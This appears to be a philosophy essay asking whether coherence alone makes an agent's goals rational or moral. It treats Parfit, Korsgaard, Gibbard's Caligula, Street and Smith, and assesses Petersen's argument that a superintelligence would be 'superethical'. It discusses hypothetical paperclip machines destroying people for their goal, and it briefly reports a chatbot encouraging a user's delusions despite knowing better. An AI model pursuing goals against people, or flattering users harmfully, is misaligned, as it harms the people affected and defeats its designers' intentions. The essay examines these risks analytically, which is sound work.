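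Feldman and Hazlett describe someone wondering whether to have a child. She wants to care for a person from the start of their life, but she also wants to sleep through the night and worries about the carbon emissions. She has thought hard about it and hasn't concluded that either choice would be better. They hold that it is fitting to desire whatever is good. Since having a child would be good in some ways and not having one would be good in others, both of her desires are fitting. If she had only one of them, she would fail to want something good. Two contradictory beliefs, by contrast, can't both be correct, because a claim can't be both true and false.

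They also think she can reasonably leave the conflict unresolved. The two options may seem equally good, or good in ways that can't be compared. The question may be too complicated for anyone in her position to answer. Or having a child may change her values so much that she has no stable standard for judging the choice. An agent considering a new final goal could easily face this last problem, since adopting the goal would change how it judged the results.

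Harry Frankfurt held that people should aim to be wholehearted, which means being clear about which side of an inner conflict they are on. Feldman and Hazlett reply that a rejected desire often persists and comes to feel alien, and that taking a side may require a person to betray part of what she cares about. For example, a woman committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line can't side wholly with either without giving up part of who she is.

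This argument counts against the idea that a rational agent must bring all its desires into harmony, but it shows less about preferences. The woman's desires conflict, but her preferences don't form a cycle, and she doesn't intend an end while refusing to take the means. She can even make a choice while remaining torn. As Feldman and Hazlett acknowledge, she lacks completeness, the axiom that Thornley thinks an agent can do without.

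Reasoning by overall coherence also carries a risk. An agent that applied Thagard and Verbeurgt's model to the woman's two clashing desires would be under pressure to give one up, even though both respond to something real.

### The man who does not mind Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three theories of what people have most reason to do:

- On the Instrumental Theory, it is whatever best fulfils their present desires.
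- On the Deliberative Theory, it is whatever best achieves what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences.
- On the Critical Theory, which Parfit favours, some desires are irrational in themselves and give no good reason to act, and others may be rationally required.

The self-directed paperclip machine could satisfy the Deliberative Theory, since it thought long and carefully. But on this theory, it would also be rational for someone to use a Doomsday Machine if, after equally careful thought, he still preferred the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger.

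A defender might answer that nobody thinking clearly would have such a desire. Parfit replies that if this is true by definition, the defender must already have decided which desires are irrational. If it is a prediction, it may be false, and even if it is true, a complete theory should still classify the desire as irrational.

Parfit's best-known example of an irrational desire is that of a man who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this attitude Future Tuesday Indifference. To rule out any excuse, he stipulates that the man knows how much the agony will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. The man's only ground for preferring the agony is that it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks that this is no reason, and that it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.

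Although the example is bizarre, Parfit compares it with cruder versions of familiar attitudes. Many people care less about pains that are further away in time. In a cruder version, a man cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because three weeks at half weight count as only one and a half. Many people also care more about their own community. In a cruder version, a man gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but won't help those who live a mile and a quarter away. Each man draws an arbitrary line, and Parfit thinks this makes their concerns irrational.

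He considers it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, or that is worth avoiding, but he doesn't object to desires just because they are odd. He thinks that people who love cold showers are not irrational, and he calls a wish for parsley on the moon an excellent whim. A fondness for paperclips might not be irrational either, for the same reason.

### What happens on Tuesday morning

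Whether the man is also incoherent depends on how he feels when Tuesday arrives. Sharon Street, who defended Future Tuesday Indifference in a 2009 paper, considered two possibilities.

In one case, which Petersen recounts, a woman called Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes it will no longer be in the future, and that she will be horrified and cancel. She therefore has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plan. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself". Hortense could avoid this conflict by paying for the anaesthetic, but then she would behave much like anyone else.

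Hortense has a problem even by her own standards. If she can postpone the operation on the day, she will move it to the following Tuesday, because she doesn't yet mind having it then, and she will do the same a week later. If the hospital charged for changes, she could end up paying a fee every week.

Street's other possibility is Indy, a creature for whom the pattern is coherent. Perhaps because of a strange evolutionary history, Indy becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals. He doesn't mind the pain while he has it, so he has no reason to dread it beforehand or regret it later. He seems much less irrational than Parfit's man was supposed to be.

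Richard Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy's preferences may depend on how much pain bothers him, as most people's do, and not on Tuesdays as such. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday.

Chappell therefore proposes a third reading, on which the man's psychology is the same all week and his preference is about Tuesdays as such. Chappell tests for this preference with a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. One session inflicts intense suffering on a Tuesday, after convincing the man that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain, and the other inflicts moderate suffering on a Wednesday. A man with genuine Future Tuesday Indifference will choose the Tuesday session. If Indy chooses the Wednesday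 session, he wasn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the Tuesday session, he no longer seems reasonable.

Suppose that intense pain normally counts as −10. The three agents then differ as follows:

| Agent | Tuesday's pain, judged on Monday | The same pain, judged on Tuesday | Does the pain cause suffering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hortense | 0 | −10 | Yes |
| Indy | 0 | 0 | No |
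| Chappell's man | 0 | 0 | Yes, in the machine |

Chappell's man is the most useful of the three for testing whether coherence is enough. He is an ideally coherent eccentric, an imagined agent whose values are bizarre or evil but fully consistent. A single utility function describes him all week. It subtracts points for pain on every day except Tuesday, so intense pain on Tuesday scores 0 and mild pain on Wednesday scores, say, −1. As long as the day can count as part of an outcome, he satisfies all four axioms.

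Chappell finds the man as irrational as ever, but offers only intuition in support. Someone who doesn't share the intuition could insist that the man merely has unusual priorities. It is hard to maintain this while picturing him in the machine, screaming and begging for it to stop, all because he preferred this to a milder pain the next day.

Bostrom replied to Parfit that such a person could still be instrumentally flawless. Petersen thinks this reply fails for Hortense, because she seems to change her final goals twice a week and Bostrom himself expects intelligent agents to protect their goals from change. The objection is fair in her case, but it doesn't apply to Chappell's man, who never changes his goals. He can plan his life flawlessly around an indifference that, if Parfit is right, he has no reason to have.

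### Arbitrary lines and coherence

A defender of coherence could still argue that drawing an arbitrary line is itself a kind of incoherence. The man hates agony on six days of the week, and agony feels no different on the seventh. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, allows that there is some rational pressure to treat like cases alike, an idea he connects with the philosopher Michael Smith. Such a rule looks procedural, not substantive, because it concerns how desires fit together rather than what is worth desiring.

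In *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, Smith rejects Parfit's arguments for basing reasons on value. In a passage Petersen quotes, Smith concludes that there "isn't a clear distinction to be drawn" between theories that accept only procedural principles and those that also accept substantive ones. If so, the Tuesday man might fail a demand for coherence after all.

The difficulty is deciding which cases are alike. As with Broome's rule for describing outcomes, someone has to judge first that the day of the week doesn't matter. So the line between procedural and substantive principles may well be blurred, but only because applying the procedural rule requires some view about what matters.

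A person can also obey the rule by changing for the worse. Chappell points out that the man could treat all days alike by becoming indifferent to future agony on every day. Chappell thinks this would only make the error worse and might make him "more consistently irrational". A paperclip machine that spared people whose names began with B could likewise remove the arbitrary exception by sparing nobody.

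Smith had once hoped to close this gap. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people's final desires are open to criticism if they are not suitably general, coherent and unified. He recognised that desires could pass this test and still be arbitrary, since people can coherently want very different things. So he added that a desire is beyond criticism only if everyone whose desires had survived all the other criticism would share it.

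With this condition, coherent reasoning can settle which goals are rational, but only if all coherent reasoners would end up agreeing. Smith held that nothing is desirable for its own sake unless they would. On this view, one ideally coherent eccentric could undermine everyone's values. If Chappell's man could reason perfectly and still not mind agony on Tuesdays, then avoiding that agony would not be desirable for its own sake, even for the rest of us. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now thinks that this approach fails and looks instead to the nature of agency, the subject of the next section.

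### The cost of letting coherence decide

Philosophers who use "rational" to mean "coherent" can call the paperclip machine's goal rational by definition, but that leaves open whether the machine has reason to pursue it. Subjectivists make the more ambitious claim that an agent's reasons depend on its desires. On the simplest version, final desires are not open to criticism at all. More sophisticated subjectivists require an agent's desires to fit together, but hold that if they do, nobody can fault its goals. On this view, the paperclip machine has as much reason to pursue its goal as anyone could have to pursue theirs.

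Parfit's main objection is that this view gives the wrong answer about agony. If someone doesn't now care about agony that he will suffer later, this view seems to imply that he has no reason to avoid it. David Sobel has suggested that subjectivists can answer by adding the principle that if a person will later have reason to get something, he has reason now to help bring it about. On this principle, the man has reason now to prevent the agony because he will hate it when it comes.

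Chappell replies that Sobel's principle may explain why the man has reason to act, but not why he has reason to want to avoid agony. Chappell also objects that the principle treats the later desire as important only because it is a desire, so an equally strong future desire to be in agony, or to count blades of grass, would carry just as much weight. The principle wouldn't help the paperclip machine's victims either, since it concerns only the agent's own future reasons, and the machine will presumably go on wanting paperclips.

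Chappell also finds it puzzling that someone could have reason to pursue an end that he has no reason to want. Normally, a means is worth taking because the end is worth achieving. If no end is worth achieving, he argues, then telling people how to reach their ends is like laying irrigation pipes with no water to run through them. A subjectivist can answer that desires give people reason to pursue their ends. Coherence can't settle this central disagreement, because it concerns how means and ends fit together.

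Parfit holds instead that everyone has reason to want to avoid agony because of what agony is like. On this view, coherence never settles whether a goal is rational. The view requires facts about what is worth wanting that don't depend on anyone's desires, and some philosophers find such facts too strange to believe in. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit replied that people who deny that there can be reasons for caring should also deny that there can be reasons for believing, and might then as well give up philosophy and science.

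A conspiracy theorist's beliefs may be perfectly consistent, but he still needs evidence that they are true. The comparison with goals is limited, though, because beliefs aim at truth and, as Smith notes, it isn't obvious what plays the same role for final desires. Parfit's best candidate is the nature of the thing desired, such as how agony feels to the person in it. If he is right, an agent could have perfectly coherent goals and still fail to see that how agony feels is a reason to avoid it.

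## Whether coherent agency leads to morality

Parfit looked for reasons in the nature of the things people want. Constitutivism looks for them in what it takes to be an agent. It holds that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent. Similarly, a house is supposed to give shelter, so a house without a roof is defective whatever its builder prefers. If moral norms are among those that bind every agent, a wicked agent violates a standard that it relies on whenever it acts, and coherence, fully worked out, would lead to morality.

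*Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* (Pauer-Studer, 2017) describes two forms of the contradiction that Kant saw in acting on an immoral principle. Sometimes we can't conceive of a world where everyone follows the principle. If everyone borrowed money on false promises, for example, nobody would believe the promises, so nobody would lend. In other cases we can conceive of such a world but could not rationally will to live in it.

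Whether the paperclip machine could will that everyone follow its principle depends on how we describe that principle. If the principle is to turn all available matter into paperclips, the machine would welcome everyone following it, even if the others melted it down. But suppose the principle is to use others as material for whatever goal one has. The machine could not will that everyone follow this, because staple-makers would then turn its factories into staples. Even on the second description, the machine's actual aims don't conflict, since it wants to use others without being used by them, and it could get both. It contradicts itself only if it has already accepted that it may act only on principles everyone could follow, so anyone arguing from agency to morality has to show that every agent accepts this.

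### Korsgaard's four steps

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has made the best-known attempt. She separates two things that Kant ran together. One is the requirement to act on some law or other, and the other is the moral law, which requires acting only on principles that all rational beings could agree to follow together. Someone who always acts on the desire of the moment has a law of a kind, and so does an egoist. "Always do whatever makes the most paperclips" is a law too. Korsgaard's argument, which she published in the 1990s, tries to get from the first requirement to the second:

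1. A reflective agent needs reasons. She can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. Her reasons come from her practical identities, which are descriptions under which she values herself, such as "mother" or "doctor".
3. Valuing herself under any such description commits her to valuing her own humanity, meaning her capacity to set ends and act for reasons.
4. Reasons are public, so she must value humanity in other people as well.

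The first step requires an agent that can question its own desires. People can do this, though Korsgaard thinks other animals can't. She argues that even someone who always gives in to the strongest desire is treating its strength as a reason. The paperclip machine that reviewed its inclinations before settling on a goal seems to qualify, but a chess program does not.

The second step of the argument is that an agent's reasons must express some idea of who she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) gives the example of Camille, who values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover. These practical identities give her obligations to her pupils, her compatriots and her friends. But a member of the Mafia also has a practical identity, and it may require him to kill. Korsgaard answers that he can't justify killing by principles that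 hold for everyone, but this answer relies on the rest of the argument.

The third step starts from the fact that Camille could give up any one of her practical identities, for example by quitting painting or leaving France, but not all of them, because she would then have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard infers that Camille's need for an identity comes from her humanity, and that she can't take her particular identities seriously without valuing that humanity. Kant argues more briefly that people regard things as important because those things are important to them, so they must regard themselves as important.

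This step assumes that ends get their value from the people who choose them. An agent that believed paperclips were valuable in themselves would not need to trace their value back to itself. Korsgaard would consider that belief mistaken, but it is coherent.

The step also assumes that whatever makes other things valuable must itself be valuable, which several critics deny. Medicine is valuable only because people get ill, for example, but that doesn't make illness valuable. Korsgaard can reply that choosing an end is different, because the person who chooses it confers value on it and so must have the standing to do so. Other critics suspect that this reply assumes the value of humanity, which the argument was supposed to establish.

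Korsgaard admits that consistency can't justify the fourth step. It can require Camille to accept that Auguste's desires give him reasons, just as hers give her reasons, but not that his desires give *her* reasons. A chess player can likewise recognise that her opponent has reason to win without having to help him.

She relies instead on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language only one person could ever understand. If a man used "S" for whatever sensation made him feel like saying "S", he could never use the word wrongly, so it would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are public in the same way. If you call out to a friend in the street, you give her a reason to stop, and if she hurries on she will probably feel she owes you an excuse. If a man is tormenting you, you can ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He would resent it and think the other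 person had a reason to stop. Korsgaard argues that he must then admit he has the same reason to stop tormenting you.

Wittgenstein's argument shows, at most, that other people must be able to understand a person's reasons, not that they must share them. A cruel torturer relies on understanding exactly what his victim is asking for, but he doesn't treat it as a reason to stop.

### The coherent Caligula

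In *Morality as consistency in living*, a response to Korsgaard, Gibbard (1999) imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula makes no logical mistakes and takes effective means to his end, so his outlook seems perfectly consistent.

In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) calls plans inconsistent if no complete plan for living, covering every situation that might arise, could include them all. It is inconsistent, for example, to plan to spend today both in a lecture hall in California and on top of Mount Kenya. Caligula is consistent, because "in every situation, do whatever causes the most suffering" is a complete plan. Gibbard also thinks that all planning starts from considerations that people give weight to without further ground. Most people count suffering against an action in this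 way, while Caligula counts it in favour.

Caligula can accept Korsgaard's first two steps. He may feel an urge to spare a prisoner, reflect on it, and reject it as unworthy of someone who values suffering. He rejects the third step because he sees no need to value humanity, in himself or in anyone else. Even if he came to value his own humanity, he could still reject the fourth step.

Korsgaard replies that Caligula is mistaken by his own standards, although he may never realise it because he reflects badly or knows too little. This reply depends on her third and fourth steps, which are supposed to reveal the mistake. Another Kantian, Stephen Engstrom, grants that a coherent Caligula is conceivable, but argues that general facts about moral feeling and people's dependence on one another rule out any reason to maximise suffering. This may be a better reply, but it no longer faults Caligula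 for incoherence.

Gibbard can condemn Caligula without finding him inconsistent. He thinks that judging what someone ought to do is a kind of planning for what to do in that person's position, however unlikely we are to be in it. Someone who judges that Caligula ought not to torture is therefore planning not to torture if they were in his place. The consistency of Caligula's plan gives them no reason to change their own.

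### Acting as a whole person

Korsgaard later developed a different argument, which starts from the difference between an action and something that merely happens in a person. *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 2008) contrasts Hume's picture of the mind, in which reason and passion fight for control, with one she finds in Plato and Kant, in which they have different jobs, like the parts of a state under a constitution. A state goes to war when its government decides to through its proper procedures, not when a few angry citizens raid a neighbouring country. Similarly, Korsgaard holds that a movement is a person's action only if it comes from the person as a whole, and that an action is good if the way the person chooses it unifies them.

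She connects this unity with morality by arguing that nobody can act on a reason that applies to only one case. If a person's reasons changed completely from moment to moment, nothing would distinguish that person from their passing impulses. So an agent has to act on principles that apply across cases.

This is a good argument for some consistency over time, but Caligula has that. He tortures for the same reason every day.

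The view also makes it hard to explain how anyone can do wrong. If only people who follow the moral law are unified, and only unified people act, then a murder is something that happens in the murderer, and it is unclear why we should blame him. Korsgaard's first answer is that unity comes in degrees. A bad action is still an action, though a defective one, just as a badly built house is still a house. But Pauer-Studer objects that doing evil often takes careful reflection and planning, so an evil person may be highly unified. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, likewise argues that Korsgaard's theory can't account for evil actions and evil people.

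Korsgaard's other answer is that a person can be governed by the wrong law. Plato described cities organised around honour or wealth, and souls that correspond to them. The worst is the tyrannical soul, which is ruled by a single obsession. That is a fair description of both Caligula and a paperclip maximiser. However, Pauer-Studer points out that this answer conflicts with Korsgaard's case for morality. Korsgaard had argued that an agent who governs herself must have the categorical imperative as her law. If the agent could govern herself by an obsession instead, then being an agent doesn't commit her to morality.

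Korsgaard might say that everyone who acts is at least trying to follow the principles of practical reason, and that wrongdoers follow them badly. This describes a clumsy benefactor who means well and humiliates the people he helps, but not Caligula, who isn't trying to be kind.

Pauer-Studer's solution treats the categorical imperative as a rule that defines the practice of morality, not agency in general. A chess player who once moves a pawn sideways has made a mistake, but if he keeps doing it, his opponent will conclude that he has stopped playing chess. Similarly, someone who breaks a moral rule is still a moral agent, while someone who rejects morality outright may not be. This makes bad action easy to understand, but it allows Caligula to reject morality and still be an agent.

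### Street's Humean constructivism

Constructivists hold that facts about reasons depend on the standpoint of agents who value things. Korsgaard thinks that every such standpoint leads to morality, whereas Sharon Street thinks that an agent's reasons follow from its own values and the ordinary facts. Street therefore accepts that a coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. Her view is called Humean constructivism because it holds that the values an agent starts with are contingent and that reason alone doesn't supply them.

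An agent can still be wrong about its reasons. If a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately and flying is the only way to get there in time, she has reason to fly even if this hasn't occurred to her. If a man with a nut allergy judges that he should eat a bowl of chilli that contains nuts, his judgement that he should live a long and healthy life overrides this, because many more of his other values support living that long and healthy life. But such corrections always draw on values the agent already has, and Caligula has none that favour mercy.

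Street argues for accepting this result partly by elimination. She rejects realism, the view that there are facts about reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and she thinks Kantian attempts to derive morality from agency fail. If she is right about both, Caligula's reasons can only come from his own values. This argument is no stronger than her objections to realism and to the Kantian attempts, but Korsgaard's difficulties support the second objection.

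Street also separates moral reasons from reasons overall. On her view, torture is still morally wrong, Caligula is still vicious, and everyone who cares about his victims has reason to stop him. She denies only that the wrongness of torture gives *him* a reason to refrain, just as a smuggler can break the law without having any reason of his own to obey it. So she is not excusing Caligula, although saying "he has reason to do it" would normally sound like a defence.

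People may also struggle to imagine a fully coherent Caligula. In defending Future Tuesday Indifference, Street argued that intuitions about coherent eccentrics are unreliable because readers picture an ordinary human mind with one strange value added. A human tyrant wants admiration and company and fears pain, so his cruelty probably conflicts with much else that he values. A Caligula without such conflicts would be more like an alien than a Roman emperor.

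Street argues that morality can keep its authority even if people could have valued something else, comparing it with love. A father knows that he would not love his daughter if he had never met her mother, but he loves her no less. Michael Bratman objects that this shows only how strongly love moves people, not whether it gives them reasons, since Caligula's love of suffering moves him strongly too.

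Critics say that the view produces both too many reasons and too few. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* (Levy 2019) illustrates the first problem with Caligula, who would have a reason to torture people for fun. The second arises when someone could save a drowning child without any sacrifice but doesn't judge that there is any reason to. Separating moral reasons from reasons overall doesn't fully answer these critics. They think not only that Caligula does wrong, but also that his victims' agony gives him a reason not to torture them, which Street's view denies.

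Levy adds a problem about incoherent agents. A woman in a café judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also the reverse. On Street's view, someone who knowingly holds both judgements hasn't really made either, so neither creates a reason. The woman then seems to have no reason to choose either dish, although both are cheap and nourishing. The rule that settled the chilli case doesn't help, because neither judgement matters much to her. If she became coherent by dropping one judgement, she would gain a reason without any change in the soup or the salad. The paperclip machine's early deliberations might have been like this, since it started with conflicting inclinations.

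### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch's objection applies to constitutivism even if someone improves on Korsgaard's argument. Suppose being an agent does commit one to morality. Caligula could still reply that he is content to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but not subject to agency's norms. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces around to make attractive patterns can agree that chess players must try to checkmate their opponents, but say that he isn't playing chess and ask why he should.

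The usual reply is that people can give up chess but not agency. Korsgaard holds that we have no choice but to act, because whatever results from a choice is an action, as Garnett explains in a review of her work on self-constitution. Others, such as David Velleman, add that the shmagent's question is self-defeating, because anyone who asks whether there is reason to be an agent is looking for reasons and is ready to act on them, as agents do.

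Enoch answers that being unable to escape an activity doesn't give anyone reason to follow its rules. If a jailer forced a prisoner to play chess every day for life, that wouldn't give the prisoner a reason to win. Constitutivists can reply that the prisoner can ask for a reason from a standpoint outside chess, while nobody has a standpoint outside agency. This is a fair reply to someone who asks for reasons while rejecting every standard for having them. But Caligula accepts that he needs effective means to his ends, and doubts only that he needs to value humanity.

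Whether morality follows from agency depends on how much the constitutivist includes in the idea of an agent. If an agent is just something that chooses and acts, Caligula can't avoid being one, but it is hard to see how morality follows. Morality follows easily if agents by definition respect others, but Caligula was never an agent in that sense. *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (Samuel, 2022) describes something like a consensus that no substantive morality follows from an uncontroversial account of agency. Samuel thinks this misses Korsgaard's main purpose, which was to explain how moral facts could have any grip on us. Her theory may still fail to explain this for Caligula, since moral facts have no grip on him.

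### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith, who once hoped that all coherent reasoners would agree on what is desirable, now tries to derive morality from a much more minimal idea of agency. He defines an agent as something with the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy its desires. Just as a good toaster does well what toasters do, an ideal agent fully has and exercises these two capacities, whatever else it wants. In Smith's view, what an agent has reason to do depends on what its ideal counterpart would want.

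Smith argues that an ideal agent needs some particular desires:

- Its desires could distort its beliefs, as when a gambler who badly wants a horse to win overestimates the horse's chances. So it would want not to interfere with its own thinking.
- Its plans take time, so they depend on its later self being able to think and act. It would therefore want to help its later self keep these abilities, and not to interfere with their use.
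- Other agents have the same abilities and need the same protection, and Smith sees no good ground for treating them differently from one's own later self. So it would want to help them and not interfere with them either.

If this is right, everyone, including Caligula, has reason to help others and leave them free to run their lives, because even Caligula's ideal counterpart would want both. Smith can also explain bad action more easily. On his view, a bad agent is a poor example of its kind, like a toaster that burns the bread, but it can still act.

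The first stage needs more support, because the gambler could avoid wishful thinking without wanting to avoid it. He might simply be careful about evidence, or not care enough about the race for his wishes to affect his judgment. And even if he wants to think clearly, he may want this only because it helps him win money, whereas Smith's argument requires every ideal agent to want it for its own sake.

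The last stage is the most doubtful. A poker player who wants to think clearly for the rest of the evening doesn't have to want the same for her opponents, because they, unlike her later self, will be playing against her. Smith could call this distinction arbitrary, like the one drawn by Parfit's man, who helped flood victims only within a mile of his home. But she has a reason for her distinction that the man lacked. As with pain on Tuesdays, someone has to judge whether the difference matters before calling the distinction arbitrary.

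### An agent without human needs or a social history

Some arguments for morality rely on facts about people that may not be true of machines. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, argues that people must reason in ways that others can follow because they are limited, vulnerable and dependent on one another, and no instinct coordinates them. A group of such beings can't coherently adopt principles that destroy the agency of some of its members. This argument is a promising basis for human morality and could apply to a weak machine that needed people's cooperation, but it would stop applying if the machine became able to run its mines and factories alone. Engstrom's reply to Caligula has the same limitation because it also relies on mutual dependence.

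If Korsgaard's four-step argument works, it binds any machine that reflects on its goals, because by "humanity" she means a rational capacity. But a machine whose goal is to make paperclips may not value itself under any description. It would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips, so it seems to regard itself as equipment. Korsgaard could answer that the machine treats its own reflection as having authority when it acts on a goal it chose. That is plausible, but the machine could trust its own conclusions, as people trust a good calculator, without thinking that anything with the same capacity deserved respect.

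She might conclude that such a machine isn't really an agent, but it could still harm people who got in its way. Even if people can't avoid being agents, engineers don't have to build machines that are. They could build a system that predicts, plans and makes paperclips without ever asking whether it has reason to. This system would be a working shmagent, and the reply that a shmagent's question is self-defeating would not apply to it, because it doesn't ask the question.

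Samuel proposes that agency consists in social relations in which agents recognise one another. On this view, a machine that had developed alone would not yet be an agent, however well it planned. If a machine and the people it dealt with had long held each other to their promises, it might become one, and moral demands would then apply to it through those relationships. Samuel thinks the most promising version of this idea is based on actual forms of social life instead of trying to deduce moral rules from recognition in general. If so, the kind of society the machine joined would matter a great deal. A machine trained on human writing has a lot of information about such relationships, but that is different from having taken part in them.

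For Street, a machine's history matters only because it helps to determine the machine's values. If the machine takes paperclips to be worth making, and this fits with all its other values, it has reason to make them. Since it lacks human needs, it also lacks most of the reasons it might have had not to. Its designers would then influence what it has reason to do as well as what it does. In later work, Street suggests that ethics could be objective if every agent faced some problem to which ethics was the best solution. Her candidate is the problem of loss. Anyone attached to particular people or things will eventually lose them, and she draws on Buddhist thought to argue for a wider, more compassionate point of view that isn't vulnerable in this way. It isn't clear that the paperclip machine has this problem, since it can replace a lost paperclip with another just like it.

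Smith's argument seems the best suited to machines, since his idea of an agent mentions only knowledge and the satisfaction of desires. The paperclip machine's goal gives it reason to keep its beliefs accurate and its later versions working, to help other paperclip-makers, and to hinder anyone who needs the steel for something else. Smith would say that the machine has reason to help both groups because its ideal counterpart would. Even if he is right, the machine might never want to help both.

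## Petersen's argument from coherent goals to ethical conduct

On Smith's account, an agent could have reason to help people without wanting to help them. Petersen's argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* would close that gap if it succeeds, because it concerns what a superintelligent machine would come to want. He thinks Korsgaard's argument from coherent agency to morality is too controversial to rely on, since a coherent Caligula seems possible. But he thinks coherence might still lead to ethical conduct if the agent also believed that it is software, that it can have copies, and that people made it for a purpose.

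He argues as a devil's advocate. Bostrom had warned that a superintelligence could easily wipe out humanity, and Petersen tries to show, from premises Bostrom already accepts, that the danger is smaller than Bostrom thought. The size of the danger matters to him because money spent on making AI safe could have fed people who are starving now. The argument goes as follows:

1. Any goal that is even slightly abstract is too vague to program in full.
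2. So the machine has to learn what its goal is.
3. It learns this by seeking coherence among its goals and beliefs.
4. Coherence has to hold over time, so the machine's goal must fit with the goals of its future selves.
5. For software with copies, no sharp line separates future selves from other successors.
6. The machine's designers are related to it as it is to its successors, so its goal must fit with theirs and, through them, with everyone's.
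7. Finding a goal that fits with everyone's goals is ethical reasoning, or close to it.

Petersen finds the first five steps in Bostrom's own work. The last two are his addition.

### Teleological threads

The early steps of the argument rely on specificationism, the idea of making vague ends more definite. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operations and memory locations. Paperclips are not much easier to define. A programmer could show the machine a sample and tell it to make more things like that, but would then have to specify whether "like that" refers to the clip's shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

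Petersen uses the example of Hortense to show that coherence extends over time. Hortense plots against her own Tuesday self, so she seems more like two agents fighting over a body than like one agent. He concludes that shared goals help make someone a single agent over time. Someone who imagines a future self with fundamentally different final goals is arguably imagining a different person.

Bostrom had suggested something similar about software. Most people value their survival for its own sake, but a program that can switch bodies, duplicate itself, swap memories and download skills may not care whether any particular copy survives, as long as something carries on pursuing its final goals. He thought a population of such programs might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. For some purposes, it would make sense to divide the soup into "teleological threads",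 each made up of processes with the same final values, whatever their bodies, memories or abilities.

Suppose the paperclip machine runs in a factory in Leeds, sends a copy of itself to Osaka and then shuts down. The Osaka copy has new hardware and soon replaces half its memories, but it still makes paperclips, so the thread continues. If a fault changed its goal to making staples, the thread would end, even if its hardware and memories were the same as the day before.

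Petersen calls the later members of a thread successors and the earlier ones predecessors. The machine directs its successors towards its own goal, and he argues that it will also see that its designers directed it towards theirs. In his view, this makes them its predecessors, even though they are made of flesh. A superintelligence could easily work out why people want paperclips and why they wouldn't want the whole planet turned into them. It would therefore make its vague goal more definite by aiming for useful paperclips, which require paper and people to use them.

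The designer might be a mad scientist who wants to turn everything and everyone into paperclips. Petersen replies that she has predecessors too, and that the machine will see no sharp line between her goals and other people's. It will find that these goals conflict and look for the most coherent way to combine them, as it already does with its own conflicting goals. He thinks that doing this for all creatures is plausibly what ethical reasoning is, because utilitarians and Kantians both ask people to reason impartially about their own goals and those of others. A superintelligence would be exceptionally good at it, which is why he calls it "superethical".

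### Vague goals without interpretation

The argument assumes that a machine with a vague goal has to work out what the goal means. But a vending machine may accept a foreign coin that happens to have the right size and weight, even though its designers never decided whether such coins should count. The mechanism accepts or rejects any coin without working out what the designers would have said.

A paperclip machine could deal with staples in the same way. "Make as many paperclips as possible" may be vague in its designers' heads, while the mechanism they built gives a definite answer in every case. Nate Soares makes a related point in an abstract in *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. He writes that a superintelligent machine will act as its designers programmed it to, which may be a poor fit with what they intended.

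Petersen could answer that a superintelligence is far more flexible than a vending machine, so it would constantly meet unfamiliar cases, notice when its verdicts conflicted, and have to reconcile them. This is plausible, and it supports the claim that a superintelligence would do some coherence reasoning. But the verdicts would be its own, and nothing about reconciling them requires it to consult its designers.

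### Understanding the designers without obeying them

A tenant who learns from the architect's plans that the small bedroom was meant to be a nursery may still put a desk in it. She understands the architect's intention but has no reason to follow it unless she wants a nursery or cares what the architect thought. The paperclip machine could likewise explain in detail why people wanted paperclips and still melt down every office to make more.

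The best defence of Petersen is that the tenant already knows what she wants, while the machine is still finding out. If its goal is unsettled, its designers' intentions seem to be the kind of information it needs. This would be true of the machine with Bostrom's sealed envelope, because its goal refers to his intentions. If its goal instead came from a reward for the sight of large piles of clips, his intentions would help to explain why it had that reward, but it could interpret the reward without adopting them. Designers might build a machine that deferred to their intentions, but it would then be friendly because of their work, and Petersen wanted to show that any superintelligence was likely to be ethical.

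Language models now provide some evidence about this step. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that current AIs learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have to understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early in their development. It also accepts that an AI can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* gives the example of ChatGPT, which will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them.

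So understanding people's intentions may be easier than getting an agent to follow them. Chatbots usually try to follow their users' intentions, but their developers train them to. Their helpfulness is therefore weak evidence that understanding alone would make them helpful.

If a thread runs from the paperclip machine back to its designers, a similar one seems to run from the designers, like all people, back to natural selection, which favoured desires that led to reproduction. Yet people who learn about natural selection don't conclude that they should have as many children as possible, and many use contraception.

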